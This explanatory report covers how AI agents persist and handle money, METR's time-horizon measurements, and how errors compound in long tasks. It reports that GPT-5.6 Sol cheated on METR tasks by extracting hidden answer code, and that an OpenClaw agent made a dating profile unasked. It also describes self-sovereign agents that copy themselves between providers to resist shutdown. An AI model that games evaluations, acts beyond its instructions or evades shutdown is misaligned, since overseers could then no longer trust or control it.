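# Will autonomous AI agents become more persistent and economically active, and what would that mean for governance?

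## What is a persistent, economically active AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools and run in a loop, so that it takes actions towards a goal and reacts to the results. The model is usually a large language model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, an agent can send an email, change a file or place an order. By the end of 2025, agents were ordinary commercial products. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents, of which 12 were chat applications with tools attached, five worked mainly through a browser or directly on a user's device, and 13 automated business processes for companies.

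A person can use an AI agent for one errand and close it, leave it running for months, or give it a payment card. Many recent writers on AI governance expect long-running agents with money to spend to become common, and ask how law and oversight would then have to change. Writers differ widely in what they mean by "persistent" and "economically active", so it helps to clarify both terms before testing that expectation.

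### How an agent works

Suppose an office manager tells an agent to keep the office stocked with printer paper and spend no more than $200 a month. The model can't do this alone, because it only takes in and produces text. It needs a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions and runs it in a loop. Engineers often call this software a harness. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) sorts what a scaffold adds into planning, memory and tool use.

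*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the paper order would follow the same steps. The scaffold first assembles a prompt from the manager's instruction, some standing instructions and a list of available tools (here, say, a stock spreadsheet, a supplier search and an order form), then sends it to the model. The model outputs either a final message or a request for a tool call, in this case to read the spreadsheet. The scaffold opens the spreadsheet, adds the result, "three reams left", to the end of the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The next output requests a price search, and the one after that requests an order for 20 reams at $110. Once the confirmation is in the prompt, the model outputs a message to the manager with no tool call, and the loop ends.

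A simple reordering program could do much of this, but it differs from an agent in what decides the next step. *Building effective agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, distinguishes workflows, which follow code paths a programmer set in advance, from agents, in which the model directs the process as it goes. A program that orders from one supplier whenever stock falls below five reams will fail when that supplier runs out. An agent can read the "out of stock" notice and search elsewhere. That freedom also means it can buy the wrong paper or keep searching for hours, so developers often limit the number of passes through the loop.

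An agent has a principal and an operator. The principal is the person or firm it acts for, here the office manager's employer. The operator runs the agent and can change or stop it. If the employer runs the software on its own computer, it is both principal and operator. If it rents the agent from a software company, that company is the operator, and the employer may have no way to stop a bad order except to call the company.

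Autonomy is how much an agent does without a person choosing or approving each step. The manager could insist on approving every order or none while using the same model. The World Economic Forum's *From chatbots to personal assistants* treats autonomy as a design choice that should match the stakes of the task. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, define it relative to the principal and grade it on a scale adapted from self-driving cars, which starts with a system that can act only as its principal dictates. Calling an agent autonomous does not imply that it has a will of its own, and Staufer and colleagues say explicitly that they mean only automation without a person in the loop.

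Beyond this, there is no agreed definition of an agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare seven computer science definitions published between 1995 and 2024 and find autonomy in all of them. Several also mention acting over time, but none mentions money. Kolt quotes a later edition of the field's standard textbook, in which agents are expected to "persist over a prolonged time period".

### Four kinds of persistence

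Once the paper order has gone through, the agent stops running. The manager wanted the office *kept* stocked with paper, but nothing yet would make the agent check the shelf again next month. Persistence is an agent's continued operation, with its goals and memory, beyond a single task or session. People use the word for at least four things, the first of which fits this definition only loosely.

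To finish a long task, an agent may have to keep to its goal through hundreds of tool calls. Researchers usually measure the length of such a task by how long it would take a person. As Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) points out, this measures how hard the task is. It is a poor guide to how long the agent runs, since an agent might do a day's worth of human work in half an hour and then stop for good.

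An agent can remember across sessions, even though nothing runs between them, because the scaffold saves notes to a file or database and puts them into the next prompt. When the manager opens a new session in spring, the prompt already includes notes that the office prefers recycled paper and that the last supplier delivered late.

*Running continuously on a schedule* means that a timer restarts the agent's loop without anyone asking. OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal agents, does this every 30 minutes by default. It prompts the model to read a checklist, and if nothing needs attention, the model returns a set phrase that the software discards. Such a timer lets the paper agent do what the manager asked. Scheduled running does not require much memory. Users can set OpenClaw to start each scheduled run in a new session without the earlier conversation, which cuts the text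 the model processes from about 100,000 tokens (word fragments) to between 2,000 and 5,000.

An agent *continues without an operator* when it keeps going although nobody is meaningfully running it. In the mild version, the operator has lost interest or gone bankrupt but the server is still paid for. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses "persistence" only for a much stronger version, in which a system can move or copy itself between computing providers so that no single party can easily shut it down.

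### Four kinds of economic activity

An agent is economically active if it does paid work, spends money, trades or runs a business, no matter who owns the proceeds. The four kinds below are ordered roughly by how much control over money the agent gets.

An AI agent can be economically active by doing work that someone else is paid for. For example, a freelance programmer might have an agent write code, then send the code to the client and collect the fee. The agent has produced something of market value without handling any money.

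*Spending delegated money.* This category includes the paper agent and Operator, the web-browsing agent that OpenAI released in January 2025 (unrelated to "operator" in the sense above). Kolt lists ordering groceries and booking flights among Operator's uses. The agent spends the principal's money, and the principal owns what it buys.

An agent that runs a business in its owner's name handles income as well as spending, and makes the commercial decisions. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) opens with Project Vend, an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a small vending business in its office. Claude had to choose the stock, set the prices, manage the inventory and make a profit, with Anthropic as the owner.

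*Keeping and spending its own revenue.* The agent's revenue stays in an account that the agent controls, such as a cryptocurrency wallet to which it holds the key, instead of going to an owner. A self-funding agent pays for its own computing and services out of what it earns. "Its own" means that the agent controls the money, whether or not it legally owns it. The boundary of this category is also unclear. Qu and colleagues describe an agent that keeps a working balance and passes part of any surplus to its developer, which partly resembles running a business for an owner.

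An agent can rank high on one scale and low on the other, as these cases show.

| Case | Persistence | Economic activity |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw agent that checks an inbox every half hour | Runs on a schedule, with or without memory | None |
| Agent left behind on a prepaid server, sorting files | Continues without an operator until the credit runs out | None |
| Coding agent that builds a program for a freelancer's client | Finishes a long task, then stops | Does work that the freelancer is paid for |
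| OpenAI's Operator booking a flight | One short session | Spends delegated money |
| "Level 2" agent in the scheme of Qu and colleagues | Stops when its host shuts it down | Earns its keep and spends its own revenue |

The last row matters most for governance. An agent can earn its own income and still be shut down. A Level 2 agent in that scheme covers its costs but is still tied to one hosting provider or one account, so closing the account stops it no matter how much money is in its wallet.

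An agent's autonomy also varies separately from its economic activity. Anthropic had Claude rate the autonomy behind nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents on a scale from 1 to 10. Routine checks on whether computer systems were working, which have nothing to do with money, averaged 8.0. Cryptocurrency trading for profit averaged a similar 7.7, though Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real.

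### The working assumption, in three claims

The expectation behind much of the governance literature breaks down into three claims, each of which could fail without the others.

1. There will be more agents. Counting them is awkward, because one product can run as thousands of simultaneous copies and an agent can start further agents to help it. The number of separate runs, or of tasks that agents carry out, is a better guide than the number of products. A plateau or a fall in those figures lasting a year or two would count against the claim. So would growth that turned out to come from vendors putting the word "agent" on fixed workflows.

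2. Agents will live longer. That is, they will more often carry their goals and memory past a single task, run for weeks or months, and do so with less supervision. The claim would be in trouble if people went on starting an agent for each job and closing it afterwards, or went on approving its steps as often as before, even as models became able to do much more. Success at longer tasks is therefore weak support by itself.

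3. Agents will control more money. The relevant sum is what they can commit without a person approving each payment. If that sum stayed flat while the use of agents grew, or if agents filled the basket and people kept pressing the "pay" button, the claim would be wrong. A boom in work that someone else is paid for would not rescue it, since such work can grow enormously without an agent ever holding a cent.

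The number of agents could grow a thousandfold even if each one ran for only four minutes and never used a payment card. None of the claims requires an agent without an operator. An agent that a company runs for years, with a budget and an off switch, would satisfy the second and third.

### Who has reasoned from it

In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) made an early case for preparing for more agentic systems in advance. They named four characteristics that make a system more agentic, without drawing a line between agents and other software: reaching a goal without being told how, affecting the world with no person in between, acting as if to achieve a measurable objective, and making decisions that depend on one another over a long span. They expected developers to build more such systems, partly because of profit, military rivalry,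 scientific prestige and thin regulation, and thought some of these characteristics might also emerge unplanned as models improved. They weren't certain that the technical obstacles would be overcome, and predicted only that continued scaling would probably yield systems "appreciably more agentic" than those of the day. This covers the first claim and part of the second. The paper discusses money mainly as a motive for companies, and hardly as something agents would hold.

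By January 2025, Kolt took it as given that AI agents would become ubiquitous and saw only the timing as an open question. In Kolt's main example, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months, a test that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, had proposed. Kolt then asks whether the usual ways of controlling human agents would work on artificial ones.

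*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper largely by researchers at Google DeepMind, states the third claim most explicitly. It openly assumes that, unless something changes, a vast economy of agents trading with one another will emerge by accident, and that this economy will probably be "permeable", meaning that events inside it can spill over into the human economy and vice versa. The paper discusses how to design such markets and does not examine whether they will arise.

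Statements from 2026 are bolder still. In *Financing the agentic economy*, the Oxford Sustainable Finance Group sees "no obvious ceiling" to an economy of agents that start further agents, and thinks it could grow as large as the existing economy. Gardhouse and colleagues treat the spread of agents as having already happened. This literature makes less of a case that agents will last longer than that they will grow in number or handle more money. Qu and colleagues are the exception, since their definition depends on an agent's ability to keep itself going without people. They present such agents as possible in the near term but not yet achieved with existing technology.

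## How large a task can an agent finish alone, and how fast is that changing?

There is little reason to run an agent unattended for long periods unless it can finish substantial tasks alone. Most of the evidence on how large a task agents can finish comes from METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models on long and difficult work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's main measure, the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%.

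### How METR measures a time horizon

METR begins with tasks that software can score, such as writing a function or training a classifier (a program that sorts data into categories). The set it adopted in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each must be one coherent piece of work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a thousand one-hour maths problems would count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could each solve one. Debugging a complex system is closer to what METR means by a long task, because each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

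Next, METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools that the agents will get. About four people usually try each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours. When nearly everyone fails a task, or there is no valid timing for it, METR uses an expert's estimate instead. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts the share of such tasks at 29%.

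Each agent then gets six separate runs at every task. Human reviewers look at suspicious runs for signs of cheating, and every run ends up as a success or a failure. METR sets these results against the human times and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. For each agent it has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t)

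Here p is the probability of success and t is the human time. The left-hand side is the log-odds of success, which is zero at 50% and about 1.39 at 80%. The number α reflects how capable the agent is overall, and β reflects how quickly its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of the human time lowers the log-odds by β. Setting p to 50% and solving for t gives the 50% time horizon, 2^(α/β). The 80% horizon is 2^((α − 1.39)/β).

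An invented agent with α = 4.8 and β = 0.6, with time measured in minutes, has a 50% horizon of 2⁸ = 256 minutes, a little over four hours, but an 80% horizon of about 50 minutes. It succeeds on roughly 92% of 16-minute tasks and 23% of 17-hour tasks. The ratio between the two horizons depends only on β. When β is small, success falls off slowly as tasks get longer, and the 80% horizon can be a tiny fraction of the 50% one.

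A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. METR examined GPT-5, an OpenAI model whose horizon it then put at 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

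METR times people who are new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

### How fast the horizon is growing

In March 2025, METR reported that the longest 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, using a new set of tasks, it found a doubling time of 4.3 months (131 days) for models released since 2023. On 20 November 2026, after adding much longer tasks, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Sustained for a year, these rates would multiply the horizon by about 3.3, 6.9 and 10, respectively.

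| METR's estimate | Basis | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Models since 2019, original tasks | About 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| January 2026 | Models since 2023, new tasks | 4.3 months | 7-fold |
| January 2026 | Models since 2024, new tasks | 2.9 months | 17-fold |
| November 2026 | Longer tasks added | About 3.6 months | 10-fold |

A one-hour horizon would grow to 11 hours in two years if it doubled every seven months, and to about 100 hours if it doubled every 3.6 months.

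METR changed both the years and the tasks it used between its headline doubling times of 7, 4.3 and 3.6 months, so they can't be read as a steady acceleration. In its January comparison, the doubling time on the original tasks was 196 days for the whole period and 165 days for models since 2023. On the new tasks, the figure for models since 2023 was 131 days, so about half of the drop from 196 to 131 days came from the change of tasks. The new tasks lowered the estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper.

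The November doubling time is also longer than the 2.9 months METR found in January for models since 2024, so it isn't good evidence of a further acceleration during 2026. A doubling every three to five and a half months since 2023 covers all of these estimates, and even the slow end of that range is faster than the trend METR first reported.

For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a particular date. METR has seen no sign of the growth slowing.

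### The newest models are hard to place

At the start of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured time horizon, at 320 minutes. That January, Cotra guessed that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, concluded that the forecast had been much too conservative, but did not take the 12-hour estimate literally; its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

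The interval is so wide because the test had few tasks left that the best models fail. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. The same model's horizon at 80% success was four hours, according to Ramez Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*, which takes the figure from METR's chart.

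The older tasks give no usable figure for some later models. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model cheated. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had run in the same scaffold. In September, METR (2026) based its testing of Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget.

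Benjamin Todd, founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal index of model capability to estimate that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. His estimate assumes that the past relation between index scores and time horizons still holds well beyond the range METR could measure reliably. It may, but the estimate is a projection and deserves less weight than the figures for early 2026.

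### Do METR's figures survive re-analysis?

UC Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian questioned the assumption in METR's formula that every doubling of the time humans need for a task makes it harder for an AI model by the same amount. They re-analysed results for 26 models, replacing log₂(t) with a flexible curve shared by all the models. They also used item-response theory, a family of methods that exam designers use to estimate candidates' ability and questions' difficulty together. In their fullest version, each task has its own difficulty, which depends partly on human time, the group of similar tasks it belongs to, and chance.

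The resulting curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. For an AI model, a typical half-hour task in METR's set is only slightly harder than a two-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The new curves also better predicted results that the statisticians had left out of the fitting.

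This makes the growth between 2023 and early 2025 somewhat less impressive. The horizon rose from under four minutes for GPT-4 to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, so much of the increase fell within the flat stretch. The rise from five hours to twelve in early 2026 was outside it. Nguyen and Fithian don't challenge the exponential trend itself, and their model doesn't use release dates.

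The human times could be wrong too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong forum post, ErnestScribbler (2026) points out that METR treats each time as exact, even when it comes from a few attempts or a guess. Carrying that uncertainty through to the final results widens the confidence intervals for the horizons by 14%. Accounting for people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%, since a task that some people fail is harder than the successful attempts' times suggest. If METR's times were all too long or all too short by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3.

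The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that doubles every horizon doesn't affect the doubling time, which would change only if the error grew or shrank with task length. ErnestScribbler suggests this could happen if more skilled people did the harder tasks, but could not test this without more data from METR. If so, the recorded times for harder tasks would be too short relative to those for easier tasks, and the true horizon would be growing even faster than METR reports.

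The growth rate is therefore more certain than any single horizon estimate. A horizon estimated at twelve hours could easily be five or thirty, even for the kind of software task METR uses.

### What happens when researchers delegate real work

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and an automatic test of success, which most jobs lack. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, covers the messier everyday work that the company's own researchers hand to coding agents. In October, the median researcher's use of these agents was worth $2,400 a day.

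From March to October, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46%, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Progress was fast, but it started from a much lower level than METR's charts would suggest, because an agent with a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks should complete well over half of three-hour tasks.

Success also varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs (the long computations that produce a model), 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives OpenAI's August to October rates for broader categories as 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты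 OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) adds 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models train and take tests.

The figure for monitoring is probably high because watching a training run for four hours can mean repeating the same short check many times, which METR would not count as a four-hour task. Writing four hours' worth of code for a large existing system, by contrast, requires the agent to keep track of many connected decisions.

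OpenAI used a looser definition of "success" in its first set of figures, published in September. According to The Rundown AI, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in that report needed a person to step in, and the charts left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. The November percentages count what agents did on their own, so combining the two reports gives the wrong trend.

### Are real horizons only minutes long?

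Naam is much less optimistic based on the same kind of data, calculating that AI models can handle real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google with 80% success. Google's figure comes from a similar chart covering a single period. OpenAI's is already adjusted upward to account for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. The corresponding estimates derived from METR's benchmark are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google, or 33 and 41 times as long. Naam adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the METR trend would predict.

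A rough calculation gives a similar answer. OpenAI's two percentages for each month are enough to draw a METR-style curve if each two-to-four-hour task counts as just under three hours and each four-to-eight-hour task as just under six.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2 hours 10 minutes |
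| Implied 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

A curve drawn through two points is crude, and the 80% figures are extrapolated to tasks far shorter than those measured. Still, the table shows why the same company's data can look so different to different readers. OpenAI's agents got much better at long tasks without becoming reliable at short ones. The 50% horizon grew more than two and a half times in seven months, doubling about every five months, while the 80% horizon hardly changed.

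Part of that flat curve may come from how OpenAI measures task length. METR times people on most of its tasks, while OpenAI estimates how long a job would have taken a person. Some jobs estimated at ten minutes will actually take two hours. When an agent fails at them, its success rate on "short" tasks falls, and so does its 80% horizon. Overestimates have the opposite effect, raising its success rate on "long" tasks. Both errors flatten the curve, so bad estimates alone can push the 80% horizon down to minutes.

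METR gives every model the same tasks, but OpenAI's researchers choose what to delegate, and the company warns that they may have changed the mix of tasks as the models improved. Its published averages don't show whether or how the mix changed. The agents have improved more than the percentages suggest if researchers now delegate harder work than in March, and less if they have learned to stop delegating work that agents do badly.

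The difference between experts and newcomers may explain part of the gap. Naam accepts that someone who knows a field may do a METR task up to ten times faster than the people METR timed. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code, 16 minutes on OpenAI's scale could correspond to as much as 160 minutes on METR's. That would shrink the 33-fold gap to about threefold, and Naam is right that it wouldn't close it. But the 33-fold figure compares real work with Naam's projection from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The last 80% horizon METR measured on its older tasks was four hours, for Mythos Preview. Using that figure, the gap is 15-fold, and the full expert adjustment would remove nearly all of it.

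Naam's argument is a good reply to anyone who reads METR's chart as a forecast of what an agent can be trusted to do in an office. But "minutes" is too pessimistic as a general statement about agents, because it applies at 80% success, to tasks that insiders sized up, at two companies. Anthropic has released less data of this sort, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

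The dispute over how fast task horizons are growing matters more than the dispute over how long they are now. A 33-fold gap between horizons on real work and on benchmarks is about five doublings. If horizons on real work also doubled every 3.6 months, they would reach today's benchmark estimates in about a year and a half. If reliability on real work improves as slowly as OpenAI's 80% figures suggest, it would take many years. So far there are only a few months of data.

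### Where judgement counts and feedback is slow

Agents have done worse on messy tasks for as long as METR has measured time horizons. METR found that their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of scoring it with automatic tests. The November 2026 update therefore included work with no simple right answer. In one task, models designed new tests of AI ability. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review. In another task, models rated philosophical arguments less well than humans did.

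Models are also getting better at designing evaluations. METR rates newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were clearly below it. This rating is somewhat at odds with the finding that no design was useful, and suggests that a design can meet METR's bar without being good enough for its own staff to use.

The lag probably comes from how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts and the training process rewards those that pass a check. A computer can check a program or a calculation in seconds, but a choice of research direction may take months to prove good or bad. OpenAI's experience fits this explanation. TechRadar reports that the company's agents struggle with research judgement and with planning experiments, and that they often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain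 serious mistakes.

It is much less clear how quickly this weakness will fade than how quickly agents are improving at software. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. METR found similar exponential growth, from different starting levels, in the other fields where it could measure horizons. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. The same agent could therefore have a horizon of days in software and minutes in another field.

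## How do agents keep working for days or weeks, and how much independence do people give them?

An agent that can finish a day's programming alone may still be unable to run for a month. Everything it needs to remember has to fit into the prompt, and someone has to leave it running and let it act without asking. Free software now handles the memory problem, at least in a basic way, but people have been slower to let agents work unsupervised. In early 2026, more than half the turns of Anthropic's coding agent lasted under a minute before the agent finished, asked a question or the user interrupted it.

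### How software keeps an agent running

The best-known always-on agent is OpenClaw. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published its first version in November 2025, and it became popular within about two months. The user installs it on a computer, connects it to a model such as Claude or GPT, and sends it messages through an app like Signal or Telegram. Suppose the office manager from earlier uses OpenClaw to keep the office stocked with printer paper.

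Every supplier email and order confirmation makes the prompt longer, and every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can process at once. After a few weeks the conversation no longer fits. OpenClaw's *Compaction* describes how the software replaces older messages with a summary and keeps the recent ones word for word. It also keeps each tool call together with its result, so it won't summarise an order without its confirmation. OpenClaw stores the full history on disk, but on the next turn the model gets only the summary and the recent messages. If the summary omits that the manager ruled out a supplier in March, the agent may well order from that supplier in May.

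Memory files are meant to prevent this. OpenClaw's *Memory* describes two kinds, both plain text: daily logs and an optional long-term file for decisions, preferences and lasting facts. Each new session begins with the logs for today and yesterday. Shortly before it summarises a long conversation, OpenClaw runs an extra turn, invisible to the user, that prompts the model to write down anything worth keeping. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works similarly. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, each session starts with a fresh context window, but instructions that the user wrote and notes that the model made from the user's corrections carry over.

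The agent carries only these notes from one month to the next, so a wrong note does lasting damage. If the model records the price of a box of paper as the price of a ream, every later session starts from that mistake. Faulty memory also caused trouble in the AI-run shop and café described in the next section.

The agent also needs something to start it. OpenClaw's half-hourly check originally ran inside the main conversation. The current version, described in OpenClaw's *Automation*, turns such checks into separate scheduled jobs, each with its own timetable, instructions and history. The scheduler saves its list of jobs, so the jobs outlast any one session. digitalknk's *HEARTBEAT.md Example*, one user's sample checklist, has the agent sort the inbox every 30 minutes, review tasks every hour, scan the calendar every two hours and check the system once a day. An incoming email or a signal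 from another program can also start a run.

OpenClaw users can also write "standing orders", which give the agent authority over a defined area of work. The manager might write that the agent may reorder paper whenever stock falls below five reams, up to $200 a month. The software adds these orders to every session, so the authority lasts until someone edits them.

In August 2026, OpenClaw's developers removed an experimental feature that picked out possible follow-ups from conversations and returned to them later without being asked. Users who want a reminder now have to create one. An OpenClaw agent can therefore run indefinitely, but mostly on schedules its user chose.

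For larger jobs, an agent can start sub-agents. Each works on one piece in its own context window and returns a result, so the main agent doesn't have to process every page the sub-agent read. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, the software engineer Addy Osmani describes a further step he calls "management by exception", in which a supervising agent works through a backlog or schedule continuously and people step in only when something fails. This works best if the software saves its state along the way, so that a crash or a wrong turn loses an hour's work instead of a week's. Claude Code has such checkpoints, and OpenClaw's tool for multi-step jobs can pause for a person's approval and then resume.

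By 2 March 2026, OpenClaw had 247,000 stars and 47,700 forks on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A star is roughly a bookmark and a fork is a copy of the code, so neither figure measures how many agents were running. There are other signs of real use. Tencent and other Chinese companies launched services based on OpenClaw, and that March the Chinese authorities restricted its use by state agencies and banks over security concerns. In February, a computer science student told reporters that his OpenClaw agent had set up a profile on an experimental dating site and was screening matches. He had not told it to do this, but he had encouraged it to explore sites made for agents, and a timer kept it running.

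### Why long jobs need recovery from errors

None of this machinery makes the agent's work correct. An agent can run for a month and still ruin the job on the second day. Toby Ord of Oxford University proposed a simple model of how errors add up in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). It assumes that an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, counting in the minutes a person would need. The probability of finishing a task of length t is then

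S(t) = 0.5^(t/T)

where T is the agent's 50% time horizon. Radioactive atoms decay according to the same formula, and Ord calls T the agent's half-life. The model fits a task that consists of many steps, all of which have to succeed, with each step equally risky for its length. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord found that this curve fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own, with one adjustable number instead of two.

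An agent with a half-life of 16 hours, the longest horizon METR thought its older tasks could reliably measure, would complete 80% of tasks that are 16 × ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 5.2, hours long. It would complete 99% of tasks that are about 14 minutes long. A 720-hour job, which would take one person 18 working weeks, is 45 half-lives long, so the agent's chance of finishing it in one undivided attempt is about one in 35 trillion.

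Longer horizons alone would fix this only slowly. Under Ord's model, the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of the 50% horizon, a gap of a little over six doublings. If horizons double every seven months, an agent that completes a task half the time today would need successors about three and a half years newer to complete it 99% of the time. At METR's more recent doubling time of 3.6 months, it would take just under two years.

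Checkpoints and retries raise the chance of success much faster. If the 720-hour job is divided into 90 eight-hour pieces, the agent has a 71% chance of completing each one. With only one attempt per piece, its chance of finishing the whole job is as low as before. That chance rises if a test catches every failed piece and the software restarts it from the last good checkpoint. With up to five attempts per piece, it reaches 82%. With no limit on attempts, the agent always finishes eventually, after about 127 attempts on average, 41% more than a flawless run would take.

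| 720-hour job, half-life of 16 hours | Chance of a correct result |
|---|---|
| One undivided attempt | 1 in 35 trillion |
| 90 pieces, up to two attempts each, all failures caught | 0.03% |
| 90 pieces, up to five attempts each, all failures caught | 82% |
| 90 pieces, unlimited attempts, 1 failure in 100 missed | 69% |
| 90 pieces, unlimited attempts, 1 failure in 10 missed | 3% |

The last two rows show how much depends on the test. Any error it misses stays in the finished work, and over 90 pieces even a fairly good test misses several. Making the pieces smaller reduces wasted effort but hardly reduces missed errors. With very small pieces, a test that catches nine failures in ten has the same effect as lengthening the half-life from 16 hours to 160, but a 720-hour job still lasts four and a half half-lives. This reliance on testing favours software, which is easy to test automatically.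 A person may have to check a market analysis or a negotiation.

Retries also help only if the next attempt might go differently, and METR's repeated runs suggest that it often won't. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a calculation by Nguyen and Fithian of how consistent those runs were. In 83% of cases, an agent either succeeded in all its runs at a task or failed in all of them, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. If one of the 90 pieces is beyond the agent, retrying will not finish the job. Someone has to notice that the agent is stuck and then change the plan, use another model or do that piece by hand.

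A month of routine duties is different from a month-long task. An agent that checks an inbox every half hour does 1,440 short jobs in 30 days, and a mistake in one need not affect the others. If it gets 99.9% of them right, it will make one or two mistakes a month. Whether that is tolerable depends on the mistake, since overlooking a newsletter matters less than sending a wrong payment. It also depends on whether the mistake gets into the agent's memory file, where it can affect later jobs, much as an early mistake can affect the rest of a long task.

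### Does an agent get more reliable as a task goes on?

Ord's model differs from the data most clearly for people. In METR's original tests, people completed about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half. At the constant failure rate the model assumes, they would have completed only 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the figure might combine results from people of different abilities.

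In February 2026, after an analysis by Gus Hamilton, Ord concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the rate probably isn't constant for agents either. Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve, a standard generalisation of Ord's formula. Written in terms of the half-way point T, it is

S(t) = 0.5^((t/T)^k)

When k equals 1, this is Ord's original model. When k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates for AI agents clustered around 0.6, and all were below 1. The estimate for people was 0.37. Newer models had longer horizons, but k had barely changed.

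| Agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours | Constant rate (k = 1) | Falling rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 5.2 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 99% horizon | 14 minutes | 50 seconds |
| Success at an undivided 720-hour task | 1 in 35 trillion | 1 in 900 |

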